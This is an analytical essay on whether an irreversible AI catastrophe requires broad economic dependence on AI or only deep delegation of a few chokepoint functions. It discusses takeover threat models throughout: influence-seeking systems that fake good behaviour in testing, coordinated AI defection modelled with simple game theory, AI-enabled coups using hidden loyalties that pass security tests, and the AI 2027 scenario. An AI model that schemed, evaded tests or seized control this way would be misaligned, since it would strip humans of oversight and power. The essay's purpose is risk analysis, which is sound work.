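# Must AI run much of the economy, or only a few critical functions, before a catastrophe becomes irreversible?

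## What breadth, depth and irreversibility mean

Researchers who study catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence (AI) look at how AI systems could contribute to civilisation-scale disasters, including ones from which humanity would never recover. Much of their work concerns delegation, which means letting an AI system do tasks or make decisions that people would otherwise handle. For example, a bank might let software decide on loans, or an army might let it pick targets.

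These researchers disagree about how much must be delegated to AI before a catastrophe becomes irreversible. Some picture AI doing most of the work and making most of the decisions before that point. Others hold that delegating a few functions would be enough, such as armed force, the power grid or AI research itself. Ordinary statistics on AI use would give years of warning in the first case, but they could stay low in the second while the danger grew within a single function.

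Part of the disagreement is about what words mean. People use "dependence on AI" to mean either that AI is used everywhere or that one particular function can't be done without it, and they use "irreversible" for anything from a sent email to human extinction.

### Breadth and depth

Breadth is the share of society's functions in which AI does a substantial part of the work or decision-making. Depth is how much of the decision-making, execution and checking AI does within a single function, and how hard it would be for people to take over.

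Two invented societies show that breadth and depth can vary separately. In Clerkland, AI drafts letters, does calculations and proposes decisions in 70% of functions, mostly office work. The staff still know their jobs, so if the AI misbehaves, a manager overrules it within the hour and they carry on by hand, though more slowly. In Gridland, people do nearly everything themselves and AI is used in only 1% of functions, but one AI system alone decides from minute to minute which power stations run and how hard. Nobody checks its decisions, and the engineers who used to make them retired years ago. Although Clerkland uses AI far more widely, switching off all AI tonight would be only a nuisance there, while Gridland would face an emergency.

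Engineers have graded automation for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for rating the AI agents that companies build for themselves, traces the practice to a ten-level scale for remotely operated undersea machines. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) sorts agents by the user's role. An operator directs every step, a collaborator plans and works alongside the agent, a consultant gives advice while the agent leads, an approver signs off only in specified risky cases, and an observer can only watch. The paper argues that the level of autonomy is a design choice and does not follow from how capable the agent is. For example, a very capable agent has little autonomy if it must ask before each action, while an agent that can only call a calculator has a lot if it runs all day unsupervised.

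A scale like this captures about half of depth, because it records the role that the design gives to people but not whether they could still do the job. The other half is fallback capacity, which is the staff, skills, equipment and procedures people would need to run a function without the AI. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) describes an organisation that keeps legal authority over a system and physical access to it, yet finds it increasingly difficult to intervene because it has no workable alternative. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind framework for handing tasks to AI agents, warns that overseers who receive too many requests for sign-off may approve them without real checks. So a function with a human approver but no trained staff may be deeper than a fully automatic one with an experienced crew ready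 to take over.

### Chokepoint functions

The 1% figure for Gridland seems too low, since almost everything there runs on electricity. Weighting each function by the number of others that rely on it would raise Gridland's score sharply. But the weighted score measures whether AI holds a chokepoint function, not breadth. A chokepoint function is one that many others depend on and that nobody can replace quickly.

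Regulators already use similar tests for other purposes. The European Union's *CER directive* (2022), a law on the resilience of essential service providers, lists criteria for judging how serious a disruption would be, including the number of users, how much other sectors depend on the service, and the degree and duration of the harm. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU authority for failing banks, counts a banking function as critical if a bank provides it to outsiders and its sudden disruption would probably do them material harm. The SRB's *Time for substitution* measures "quickly" by the time until all the failed bank's clients have either found other providers or moved in a block to one, whichever is faster. Both the number of alternative providers and their ability to take on the clients matter.

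AI is rightly not part of any of these tests, because the grid is a chokepoint even when people run it. The grid becomes relevant to AI risk only when delegation to AI there is also deep.

Armed force and AI research fit the definition less neatly than the grid does. Other functions depend on armed force for security, and on AI research for the systems they will be running in a year or two. The European tests also measure only what happens when a service stops, so they would not capture the danger of someone *using* an army.

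Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish two ways that failures can reach many functions. A cascade is a failure that spreads from one function to others that depend on it, as when Gridland loses power and then its phones and water pumps stop working. A common-mode failure is several functions failing together because they share a component. If every office in Clerkland uses the same AI model, one bad update could spoil all their work on the same morning. No office would have harmed another, so simultaneous failures don't prove that there was a cascade.

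### What counts as irreversible

Tomašev and colleagues call a task irreversible if nobody can undo its effects, and give executing a financial trade and sending an external email as examples. That sense is useful for setting software permissions, but it is far from the one at issue here. Delegation itself can also be irreversible, if people can't take the work back. Gridland could reverse its delegation, but slowly, because training new engineers would take a few years.

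An irreversible catastrophe is one of three endpoints, which Sienicki and Sienicki define as follows.

- Human extinction: no living member of *Homo sapiens* remains.
- Irreversible civilisational collapse: people may survive, but they have permanently lost the capacity to preserve or rebuild a viable civilisation.
- Permanent disempowerment: people may be alive and even prosperous, but they have permanently lost meaningful influence over where civilisation is going, along with any realistic means of getting it back.

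*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) gives a similar but shorter definition: extinction or an unrecoverable decline in humanity's potential to thrive.

A disaster can be appalling without being irreversible. One that killed billions would not be extinction if others survived, and some might, because populations are scattered and some rely much less than others on modern infrastructure. A collapse that lasted for centuries could still end in recovery, even if today's institutions never returned. Failure to recover by a given date does not show that recovery is impossible. Anyone who claims that a collapse would be permanent has to explain what would prevent recovery, and that argument is separate from explaining how the disaster starts and spreads.

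Sienicki and Sienicki put the point as a piece of accounting. Let *C* be a civilisation-scale catastrophe brought about through AI, *E* the event that humanity reaches any of the three endpoints, and *Q* the probability of avoiding all three given that *C* has happened. Then

$$P(E) = P(C)\,(1 - Q) + P(E \text{ and not } C).$$

They offer no numbers and say that the identity explains nothing about causes. To illustrate with invented numbers, if the chance of catastrophe is 10% and the chance of avoiding the endpoints afterwards is 95%, the first term is 0.5%. Evidence that AI could cause terrible disruption bears on the 10% but has little bearing on the 95%, which is the number that reflects irreversibility. The last term covers endpoints that humanity reaches without any such catastrophe, as it might if people gradually lost their influence.

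Kasirzadeh considers a version of this objection to her own account, that past collapses of civilisations did not cause extinction and were recoverable. She replies that today's world is far more tightly connected, and points to how fast COVID-19 turned from a regional problem into a global one. The pandemic is good evidence that problems can spread quickly around the world, but weak evidence that the damage would be permanent, because economies recovered.

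Disempowerment needs the same care, since a large transfer of work to machines does not always disempower people. People delegate constantly and keep the ability to change the arrangement. Sienicki and Sienicki's criterion is whether people can still, through their institutions, challenge decisions and revise the aims and rules under which AI operates. This does not require people to supervise every action or understand every component. An electorate could keep every formal right to challenge decisions and revise the rules, yet be unable to use any of those rights.

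### The two claims

With these terms the disagreement comes down to two statements.

> The breadth claim: a catastrophe cannot become irreversible through AI unless society depends on AI across most of its functions.

> The critical-functions claim is that AI can make a catastrophe irreversible even in a society that has delegated only a few chokepoint functions to it, if the society has delegated them deeply.

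The breadth claim is about broad *dependence*, which requires some depth as well as breadth. Clerkland would not meet this condition, because any manager there can overrule the machine. The critical-functions claim says that deep delegation in a few places "suffices", meaning that a fault, an attack or a system with aims of its own could cause an irreversible catastrophe in Gridland with no further delegation anywhere else. This does not imply that Gridland is doomed, since its dispatcher might run perfectly for a century.

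If the critical-functions claim is true, the breadth claim is false, because a catastrophe could then become irreversible in Gridland with hardly any breadth. But disproving the critical-functions claim would not prove the breadth claim, since both can be false. Even if a few deeply delegated functions could never be enough, a catastrophe might still come about with almost no delegation, for example if a person bent on mass murder got good scientific advice from a chatbot. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that misuse can do severe harm through systems with little autonomy. If harm of that kind could ever become permanent, the breadth claim would be false even if the critical-functions claim were false too. Defenders of the breadth claim can fairly reply that they only meant catastrophes that come about *through delegation*, which excludes the chatbot case. Even then, both claims would be false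 if a catastrophe could become irreversible once AI ran a quarter of a society's functions, but not when it ran only three.

Much of the debate also confuses whether broad dependence on AI is necessary for an irreversible catastrophe with whether it is the most likely setting for one. In a made-up set of 1,000 possible futures, society depends on AI broadly in 900, and 18 of those end in irreversible catastrophe. In the other 100, society depends on AI deeply but for only a few functions, and 5 of those end the same way. Broad dependence is then the most likely setting, since 18 of the 23 catastrophes, or 78%, happen under it. It is still not necessary, because the other 5 happen without it. The narrow futures are also more dangerous individually, with a 5% chance of catastrophe against 2% for the broad ones. All three statements can be true at once, and evidence for one is often poor evidence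 for the others.

Risk models sometimes multiply their factors together, so if any factor is zero, the total is zero. Sienicki and Sienicki object that this makes every factor necessary by arithmetic, and that such a restriction needs to be justified for each path to catastrophe. A risk score that multiplies by breadth assumes a form of the breadth claim, that there is no risk without breadth, before anyone has looked at the evidence.

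### Three routes

What AI would have to control may also depend on how the catastrophe happens. In a breakdown, AI systems fail, and so do the services that depend on them, without anyone seeking power. In a seizure, AI systems, or people who command them, use their position to take power. In drift, institutions gradually stop serving people because they no longer need them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) describes this process.

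Researchers more often classify scenarios by speed. Kasirzadeh contrasts a "decisive" path, on which a superintelligent system causes an abrupt disaster, with an "accumulative" one, on which smaller disruptions weaken society until a trigger causes a collapse beyond recovery. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, groups Kasirzadeh's accumulative path with drift as gradual scenarios, and *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) puts both under a single heading. But the two differ in a way that matters for the question of breadth. Kasirzadeh's illustrative story ends with blackouts on three continents, crashing markets and wars, so it is a breakdown with a slow start, even though a cyberattack sets it off. In drift, services keep running and may work better than ever, but they no longer serve people.

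Each route depends on different facts. For a breakdown, they are which services would fail together, for how long, and how much fallback capacity would remain. A seizure depends on force and on leverage, meaning the concessions a party can obtain because others would lose much if it withheld its cooperation. Control of the grid might give a party a great deal of leverage, or that party might still need human miners, farmers and repair crews, who could also refuse to cooperate. Drift depends on whom institutions need. It seems almost by definition to require AI to take over broadly, though replacing only the soldiers and officials on whom a government relies might be enough. Drift is also slow and would leave people much more time to resist than a sudden seizure would, so it is open to Jedlička's complaint that gradual scenarios show societies sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful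 opposition.

The breadth claim covers all of these routes, so one sound counterexample on any of them refutes it, while the critical-functions claim needs to hold on only one. If broad dependence turned out to be necessary for drift but not for seizure, the breadth claim would be false, though a version restricted to drift would still be true and worth acting on.

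## The case that catastrophe needs dependence across the economy

The argument that catastrophe becomes irreversible only once AI runs much of the economy starts from the fact that machines need looking after. An AI system needs electricity, cooling, network connections, replacement chips and someone to guard the building. As long as people do that work, they can also stop doing it.

1. A catastrophe is irreversible only if every attempt to reverse it fails, including attempts decades later.
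2. People have three remedies against a system that misbehaves. They can starve it of inputs, switch it off (by force if necessary), or rebuild the function without it.
3. Each remedy fails only when people no longer do the work behind it. Starving the system fails if machines produce its inputs, switching it off fails if machines do the policing and fighting, and rebuilding fails if machines hold the factories and repair depots.
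4. That work runs through most of the economy, because supply chains are long. A power station needs steel, bearings, lubricants and lorries, and each of those has a list of its own. So a catastrophe can't become permanent until almost every part of the economy has stopped needing people.

Suppose the dispatcher in Gridland starts cutting off cities and ignores instructions. The line crews, turbine mechanics, fuel drivers and soldiers are still people. They can disconnect it and run each power station separately from the grid, badly at first, while the retired engineers train successors. Many could die in a terrible winter. But the dispatcher can't make its own spare parts, and to stay in control it would have to defeat every attempt to disconnect it, indefinitely.

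Switching AI off also does more harm when more of the economy depends on it. A society can cope with switching it off in one function, especially if, as Sienicki and Sienicki suggest, it has kept a fallback and rehearsed the changeover. If AI runs the hospitals, food distribution, payments and the grid, switching it off everywhere would stop the services people need to survive until those systems are repaired.

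### Institutions that need people

The historical support for this argument comes from *Gradual Disempowerment*, in which Kulveit and his co-authors ask why institutions serve people at all. They make six claims:

1. Economies, states and cultures currently produce roughly what people want, but nothing guarantees that they will go on doing so.
2. Two things keep them in line. One is deliberate action, such as voting and choosing what to buy, and the other is their need for human labour and thought.
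3. If they need people less, both of these weaken, and what they produce may drift away from what people want.
4. Where they already reward outcomes that are bad for people, AI may chase the rewards more effectively than people did.
5. They affect one another, so a problem in one can make the others worse.
6. If they all go wrong in a correlated way, people end up unable to command resources or influence outcomes, and in the extreme can't keep themselves alive.

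The second claim matters most to the question of how much of the economy AI must run. The paper uses "alignment" to mean how far a system satisfies what people want. It calls alignment explicit when it is deliberate and implicit when it comes from the system needing people. Implicit alignment is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it. In the United States, pay for labour has stayed at around 60% of GDP for over a century, and consumer spending is around 70% of GDP. Shops sell coffee because customers can buy it with the wages they earn from other businesses that need their work.

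States depend on people in a similar way. They need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and the paper follows the historian Charles Tilly in arguing that this need pushed governments towards more responsive institutions. Even a totalitarian state has to staff its security forces with people, who may refuse an order or stand aside during a coup. Culture has also depended on people, since an ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them, but machines could spread an ideology that had no living followers.

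Kulveit and his co-authors give rentier states as an example of states that need their citizens less. These states live off income such as oil revenue, so they depend less on taxing their citizens, and citizens take less part in politics. The rulers can use the money to keep the army and the social elite loyal, but they still need human soldiers. Under the breadth claim, AI would have to remove this kind of dependence on people everywhere.

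If the economy, culture or the state still needed people, they might use that system to rescue the other two. A state that depended on its voters could, for instance, tax AI firms heavily or forbid machines to hold certain jobs. So a defender of the breadth claim would say that all three systems have to fail together. Kulveit and his co-authors expect them to. A system that needs correcting can just as well influence the systems that would correct it, as when tobacco companies spent decades using their money to shape both policy and public attitudes. Rescuing one system can also weaken people's position in another. If automation destroys wages and the government hands out the proceeds of AI instead, the government stops relying on people's taxes and people come to depend on the government. And the pressure to replace people with cheaper machines applies inside each system separately, so none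 of the three can be assumed to keep needing people.

These are good reasons to think that the state, the economy and culture would tend to fail together. They don't show that all three must have stopped needing people before the loss becomes permanent, and they may even count against the breadth claim. If trouble spreads easily from one system to the next, a state that no longer needed taxpayers or soldiers might cause the economy and culture to fail too, even if those two still needed people when the trouble began.

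Jedlička objects that such scenarios leave out opposition. If catastrophe does need dependence across the economy, that objection is reassuring, because AI would have to overcome opposition almost everywhere. Kulveit and his co-authors anticipate this objection, arguing that countries which hold back may fall behind those that don't, so the strongest economies could be the ones where people have the least influence. That is plausible for trade and weapons, but less so for courts or schools, where a country loses little by keeping people in charge.

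### An economy that supplies itself

To survive being cut off from outside inputs, machines would have to produce those inputs themselves. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Critch (2021) tells a story called the "production web" of how this could happen.

The scenario begins with software that helps managers run their companies. The software turns out to do nearly all the managers' work, and companies that don't use it fall behind. Largely automated firms in materials, real estate, construction and utilities begin trading with one another and with manufacturers whose robots can build almost anything. Together they form a web that can run without inputs from any company outside it. Within a few years, nearly all the human workers at most of these firms leave with generous retirement packages, and machines replace them.

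Nobody stops this, because it looks like a success. Goods become very cheap, so regulators who apply competition law by looking for harm to consumers find none. The firms find banks too slow and switch to digital currencies, which leaves regulators without records of their transactions. By the time people are sure that the firms' goals don't include human survival, the facilities are well defended and people rely on them for basic needs. The firms then gradually use up or destroy things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

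Critch retells the story with engineers losing their jobs before managers, and again with banks that automate instead of being bypassed. Each version ends the same way because competitive pressure to produce drives events, regardless of who takes each step. In the version with automated banks, some people ask their governments to shut the web down. The governments find they would have to fight a civil war against both the firms and everyone who depends on them, so they leave it running.

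This is the breadth claim's argument in story form, with all three remedies failing. But it also shows that "almost everywhere" is too strong. What matters is whether the automated functions form a self-sufficient set, meaning that every input each of them needs comes from somewhere inside the set. If $S$ is the set and $I(f)$ is the list of functions that supply function $f$, the condition is

$$I(f) \subseteq S \quad \text{for every } f \text{ in } S.$$

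$S$ would have to include mining, power, chip-making, machine tools, transport and repair, as well as whatever defends them. Hairdressing, nursing, teaching and most legal work could stay outside it. Because most people in a rich country work in services, a self-sufficient set of machines might exist while most people still had jobs. How small $S$ could be is an open question, but it would probably not be very small, because chip-making has a very long supply chain.

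### The point of no recovery

Paul Christiano, who researches how to get AI systems to do what their developers intend, gave the best-known account of this kind of world in a forum post, *What failure looks like* (paulfchristiano, 2019). He described two ways people could lose control of a society that has come to run on AI.

The first part of the post describes a measurement problem. Trial and error on a huge scale is very good at reaching easily measured goals, so AI widens the gap between those goals and the ones people really have. The police can lower *reported* crime by preventing crime or by suppressing complaints, and a powerful optimiser will find the second method if it is easier. People fix such problems for a while, but eventually the fixes become too complicated for human reasoning and have to be automated too, with an easily measured goal of their own. People get richer for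 some time, and experts disagree in good faith about whether anything is wrong. People may never agree on when control was lost, which is why Christiano calls this ending a whimper. It is drift in the sense used here, and it requires broad dependence on AI because the same thing has to happen in companies, government, the press and the police at once.

The second part is about systems that seek influence. Developers train AI by trying many variants and keeping those that perform well. A system that sought influence for its own sake would also perform well, because good performance would bring it more work and trust. Developers could therefore select such systems unintentionally, and testing for good behaviour might only reward the ones that fake it best. At first these systems are useful and look harmless. As institutions rely on them more, society reaches a point at which it "could not recover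 from a correlated automation failure", meaning a failure of many automated systems at once. From then on, the systems may gain more from the aftermath of a disaster than from continuing to cooperate.

Christiano expects the disaster to come at a bad moment, such as a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. A few AI systems misbehave, the disturbance pushes others into conditions nobody trained them for, and frightened people make things worse. Unlike an ordinary breakdown, this one leaves behind influence-seeking systems that people probably can't get rid of. The post therefore combines two routes to catastrophe, a breakdown in which services collapse and a seizure of control by AI systems that makes the collapse permanent.

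Christiano's 2019 post doesn't say how much AI must run before society reaches that point. Richard Ngo, another alignment researcher, pointed out the omission in a comment after rereading the post. He asked whether AI would need to control militaries or basic infrastructure for the failure to be irrecoverable, and how well the systems would have to cooperate to stop people from dealing with them individually. He also said that he now found the scenario less likely. His question covers most of the dispute between the breadth claim and the critical-functions claim, and the post is compatible with either claim.

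*How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover* (Christiano, 2023), a talk to other researchers, describes a scenario in which AI systems are "extremely broadly deployed" "prior to anything bad happening". They design and run factories, warehouses and data centres, write most code, make most trades and would fight any war. Few people understand the most important domains, so developers train systems on whether the results look good, without following how the systems got them. AI also does most of the monitoring of other AI. Christiano says that if all the systems tried to disempower humanity, they would probably succeed. He thinks this is true even in futures that go well, where the systems could take over but don't try.

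### Why separate systems might fail together

If thousands of AI systems run the economy and one goes bad, the others can report it or stop it. A catastrophe in this broad scenario therefore needs many systems to go bad at about the same time, a difficulty that a narrow scenario avoids. There are two different explanations of why many systems might go bad together.

One is common-mode failure, which doesn't require the AIs to have motives. The shared component could be a model, a training method or a body of data. Gradient Institute's *scaling sameness* describes how a single malicious input or unfamiliar situation could cause every agent to make the same mistake at once. Having many agents check one another's work helps only if they make different mistakes. Otherwise they would all agree with high confidence, and a human supervisor would take the agreement as confirmation.

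The other explanation is that systems with similar aims face similar opportunities. Christiano points out that as long as takeover is impossible, every system would lose by trying it, so even badly motivated ones behave well. When takeover becomes possible, it becomes possible for all of them at the same time. He compares this to a revolt or a coup, which people join if they expect others to join.

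A toy model makes the comparison more exact. Suppose that a system gains *G* if it joins a takeover that succeeds, loses *L* if it joins one that fails, and gets nothing if it stays out. If it puts the probability of success at *p*, it does better by joining when $pG > (1-p)L$, which rearranges to

$$p > \frac{L}{G+L}.$$

With *L* nine times as large as *G*, a system joins only if it is more than 90% sure of success. Suppose there are 100 such systems and a takeover needs 40 of them. There are two stable outcomes: either each system expects the rest to stay out, so *p* is close to zero and none joins, or each expects the rest to join, so *p* is close to one and they all do. But if a war weakens human oversight so much that five systems would be enough, a few early defectors could lead all the others to join. Christiano also concludes, without using numbers, that the easier a joint takeover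 would be, the less stable the peaceful outcome becomes.

He also worries about what AI systems would learn when developers correct small failures. Suppose an AI system wrecks a server and its developers train it not to do that. It may learn to behave well, or it may learn that bad behaviour succeeds only when it is too big for anyone to correct. Nobody knows which it would learn. If it learns the second, training away minor incidents removes the warnings, and the first failure people see will be a large, simultaneous one.

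In the comments on the 2019 post, Ngo objected that the systems with the most influence also have the most to lose in a catastrophe, so they should police one another and strengthen the safeguards. As an analogy, he said the world might not recover if every national leader launched a coup on the same day, but this is unlikely because leaders have no strong way to coordinate and to bind one another afterwards.

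Wei Dai, a frequent writer on these questions, replied that cooperation might stop being the best way for AI systems to gain influence. The systems might expect people to organise and take their influence back, or see a chance to seize human property in the confusion. People might even give the systems more power to deal with the crisis. He doubted that the systems would need much coordination, and cited China's warlord era, when many military commanders became warlords at around the same time. He suggested that today's leaders don't do the same because most of them, especially in rich democracies, have nothing to gain from a coup.

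Ngo answered that a joint defection would be difficult among systems with about as much power as companies have now, and fairly easy among systems with as much as countries. This seems right, but it is a problem for the claim that catastrophe needs dependence across the economy. Spreading AI across thousands of independent systems makes society more dependent on AI but also makes a joint defection harder. So broad dependence alone doesn't produce the catastrophe in Christiano's second part. That also takes shared flaws or concentrated control, and a society could have either while depending on AI much less broadly.

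### Learning by doing the work

A separate argument for the breadth claim is that getting good at most things takes practice, which is only available in the real world. Reed (2026) argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that AI therefore can't become better than people at everything by improving itself inside a data centre. Many researchers expect it to do so quickly once it can do AI research, when the rest of the economy has hardly changed.

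He argues that AI companies lack the data their models would need to practise most jobs. The internet has plenty of writing about running a company or winning a negotiation, but hardly any record of the steps involved. He compares training on such writing to training a chess program on commentary instead of games. Code is the main exception, because the text of a program is the work itself.

Reed argues that even if future systems learn far more from each example, they will still need examples to learn from. Simulations don't solve this, because a system that has never done a job can't tell whether its simulated version resembles the real one. He notes that even in programming, the domain with the best data, human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a well-known test. In markets, some of the data doesn't exist until somebody offers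 people something, because their preferences come to light only when they choose, a point he credits to the economist Friedrich Hayek. He adds that isolated researchers would struggle to invent a method that lets a system learn any job once it starts, since they would need a wide range of real problems to tell a good method from a bad one.

If Reed is right, AI becomes generally capable only after companies have put it to work across the economy, so a system able to outmanoeuvre humanity would appear in a world that already used AI widely. On this view, AI must be widely used before it can become dangerously capable, whereas the argument from starving, switching off and rebuilding holds that it must be widely used before a catastrophe can become permanent. Either argument could fail without weakening the other.

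Reed warns that his claims are bombastic and invites readers to discount them. He also allows that AI companies might rebuild parts of the economy themselves to get the practice, at great expense. Two other gaps matter more here. First, he describes broad use of AI, as in Clerkland, but the breadth claim requires broad dependence on it. Second, his conclusion is about general ability, while a catastrophe might need only one or two skills. Software runs the grid and the banks, and Reed himself says it is the field where AI can progress furthest without wide deployment.

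### Necessary, or only likely?

Hardly any of these writers argue that catastrophe requires dependence on AI across the economy. Kulveit and his co-authors argue that gradual replacement could lead to permanent disempowerment even if no AI system ever tries to seize power. At most, this makes broad replacement sufficient for catastrophe, not necessary, and they present it as an alternative to sudden takeover without ruling the latter out. In the same post as the production web, Critch describes a "flash war" that could happen even if humans ran the rest of the economy. Two countries connect their attack-warning systems to automatic, all-out retaliation, one system malfunctions, and the war kills everyone. In a variant where people make the final decision, the faulty system misleads them and the result is the same.

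Christiano writes in the 2019 post that he is imagining "reasonably broad deployment", and that this becomes less likely the faster AI improves. The basic problems would then be much the same, he writes, but inside an AI lab instead of across the world. In a comment, Carl Shulman wanted him to say more plainly that AI ends up controlling armed force. Christiano replied that failure would probably come before machines could defeat a united humanity, because there are easier ways for humanity to fail than by losing a clean war. His reply weakens the step about switching a system off, which rests on the unstated assumption that people would act together, whereas he expects many of them to sympathise with the AI systems.

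In the 2023 talk, Christiano said the single most likely catastrophe would happen in a world where AI was broadly deployed. He added that you could remove almost every element of his account and some risk would remain. An audience member asked whether a large fraction of humanity would already die if the power grid went out. Christiano found that plausible, but said that a large fraction of humanity was "maybe small potatoes" beside what he had in mind. His argument was about one class of AI systems, and he thought people would probably be OK if everything trained with deep learning turned on them that day, in February 2023. Someone else suggested that the failure of every PID controller, a simple device that keeps things like temperature or speed steady, would also be a risk. He agreed that one could imagine such cases, and said that even the failure of every car might be enough to kill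 everyone. The claim he considered surprising was that AI systems might *want* to take over.

So he accepts that one widespread technology can be enough for mass death, and possibly for extinction, without AI running the economy. The four-step argument is weakest for extinction. It relies on people having unlimited time to cut off a system's resources, switch it off or rebuild, which is reasonable if they have lost control but are still alive. If they are dying, those remedies only have to fail until the last survivors are dead for the catastrophe to be irreversible. The claim that catastrophe needs dependence across the economy is therefore much easier to defend for permanent disempowerment than for extinction, where its defenders would have to show that some people would always outlast the failure of a few functions.

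## The case that a few critical functions are enough

People have often done the work an economy depends on without controlling it. Slaves, serfs and conscripts kept whole economies running for rulers they could not remove, because anyone who refused faced men with weapons. This history weakens the claim that AI must run much of the economy before a catastrophe becomes irreversible. That claim assumes that as long as people run the power stations and repair the turbines, they have a veto because they can stop working.

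Suppose a third invented society, Fortland, uses AI only to run its army and police. People grow the food, generate the power, make the chips and even service the patrol machines, so AI does perhaps 2% of the society's work. Then the machines stop obeying the government. People still do all the work behind the three remedies: starving the system, switching it off and rebuilding without it. But to starve the machines, thousands of power workers would have to strike together. To switch them off, technicians would have to enter sites that the machines guard, and to rebuild the police, somebody would have to recruit and arm a rival force. All of this takes meetings, messages and time, and armies and police are equipped to break up such efforts.

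So a remedy can fail even when people do the work behind it, if they can't or won't use it. This loosens the condition for a self-sufficient set. Let $S$ be the functions that an AI system holds, and let $K$ be the functions that people still run but will keep running on its behalf, because it can compel, pay or deceive them. The inputs no longer have to come from $S$ alone. The condition becomes

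$$I(f) \subseteq S \cup K \quad \text{for every } f \text{ in } S \cup K.$$

$S$ and $K$ together might cover most of the economy even if $S$ contains only an army. Defenders of the breadth claim have to assume that $K$ would be small or would soon fall apart. Defenders of the critical-functions claim argue that holding the right few functions would make $K$ large and keep it large for long enough.

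### Three functions that reach into the others

Whoever controls armed force and policing can control other functions by compulsion, deciding who enters a power station, who owns a factory and which officials turn up for work. This control is also hard to take back, because its holder can resist with force and courts need somebody to carry out their rulings. Deep delegation to AI also removes the possibility that soldiers will refuse orders. However, controlling armed force doesn't give the holder the skill to run a chip factory, and frightened engineers can do bad work in ways that guards wouldn't notice.

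An AI system that does AI research and development can extend its control through the later systems it designs. It influences what its successors aim at, and companies and governments then install them in other sectors for ordinary commercial reasons, so the first system never has to operate in those sectors itself. Reversal is difficult because people look for faults in AI with tests, monitoring tools and older models they trust, all of which AI research produces. If the system doing the research is also the one that needs checking, people can't rely on the checks. But a research system has no control outside the laboratory until somebody deploys its successors, and until then people can refuse to deploy them.

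The third function is the computing and software on which other sectors run, such as data centres, cloud services and operating systems. A party that controlled them could see what banks, hospitals and freight companies were doing, change what their machines did, or withhold the service. People who wanted to reverse this would have to communicate and organise, and most of them would do so over the same computers. But data centres are large, fixed in place, and need a lot of electricity. A party that controlled only computing couldn't stop a crew from cutting the cables, though it would have bargaining power because the cut would harm everyone who depends on the service.

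Each function makes up for a weakness in the others. Research produces systems that people trust enough to deploy, computing gives those systems information and somewhere to run, and armed force stops people from shutting them down. The critical-functions claim is therefore much more plausible for two or three of these functions together, which still cover very little of the economy, than for any one alone.

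### Armed force as the end state

Carl Shulman asked Christiano to be plainer about armed force, pointing to a Vox article that described half of the 2019 post as being about human irrelevance and the other half as being about machines good at persuading people. Shulman's own reading was that every effective army would be robotic by the time of the failure, so AI systems in conflict with humanity would have military power that even a united humanity couldn't overcome.

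Christiano agreed that Vox had misread him, and said that controlling the military was a central example of what he meant by "influence". But he thought that stressing robot armies would also mislead people, since they would be in trouble with or without such an army. Shulman granted that other tools could work, and that a rogue AI could act earlier against a divided humanity. But he insisted that "either way you get to AI controlling the means of coercive force", and that saying so helps people understand how the scenario ends. Christiano accepted that he had been unclear about the end state.

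Christiano and Shulman still differed over timing. Christiano placed the failure at the point where events got out of control, before any robot armies existed, because that was the last time anyone could have done something about it. In his scenario where people only fail to specify goals well, he expected the robot takeover to follow perhaps about a year later. Shulman doubted that halfway positions would last. He argued that people with fairly trustworthy AI would use it to build better AI and undo most of the damage, while people who had lost the power to reverse things would go on to lose nearly everything. He could also imagine AI systems taking over the United States and China, including their armies, while Japan's AI and robot army stayed under human control.

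This exchange supports the idea that control of force is what makes a loss of control permanent. It is weaker evidence that force alone would be enough, because both men were describing a world in which AI had already taken over much else. The patchwork also raises a problem for Fortland, because machines that seized one country's army would not control the rest of the world, and other countries might come to the rescue or at least survive.

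### Coups without soldiers

The machines in Fortland might obey one minister rather than pursue aims of their own. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that advanced AI could let one person or a very small group seize power, even in an established democracy. Anyone planning a coup today needs soldiers who will follow illegal orders and officials who will keep the government running afterwards. Any of them can refuse, leak the plan or change sides. If AI systems do those jobs, the plotters no longer need these people's cooperation.

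The paper describes three ways AI could enable a coup. Heads of government or military commanders could replace their staff with AI systems that are loyal only to them. The leaders of an AI company could build systems with a hidden loyalty that pass the army's security tests and later act on that loyalty. Or a few people could have exclusive access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at strategy, persuasion, hacking and weapons design, and use it to gain power until a coup is possible. Among other remedies, the paper recommends that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers, so that one hidden loyalty can't compromise all of them.

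AI would have to automate very little for a coup to succeed. Past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the rest of the army did not intervene. Farmers, miners and nurses usually go back to work the day after a coup, so the new ruler can stay in office without automating their jobs.

Coups are a long way from irreversible catastrophes, because juntas fall and dictators die. A coup would be permanent only if the machines would also obey the ruler's heir and no foreign power could intervene successfully. A usurper who replaces human soldiers with machines also has no human force left to check the machines. If they turn out to have aims of their own, the coup will already have given them most of what they need to seize power.

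### The order in *AI 2027*

The most detailed account of how functions might pass to AI one after another is a work of fiction. Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues (2025), in *AI 2027*, tell a month-by-month story about an invented American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival. They informed it with trend forecasts and about 25 tabletop exercises. The story has two endings, and in the one called "race" functions pass to AI in this order:

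| Date in the story | What passes to AI | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| March 2027 | Coding at OpenBrain | Choose research directions and manage teams of AIs |
| June to September 2027 | Most AI research, then much of the company's daily running and its cybersecurity | Set overall policy and read reports from AI monitors |
| November and December 2027 | Company politics and advice to senior officials | Hold every formal office |
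| 2028 | Weapons programmes, much of the military and factory planning | Build the factories, under AI instruction |
| 2029 | Most production | Work in a few niche industries or go through the motions of a job |

Research comes first because it helps OpenBrain stay ahead. By March 2027 the company is running 200,000 copies of a model called Agent-3, but its research goes only about four times faster than it would without AI, because computing power and judgement are in short supply. In June, removing the human researchers would still slow the work by half. By September the researchers can barely follow what Agent-4, the next model, is doing.

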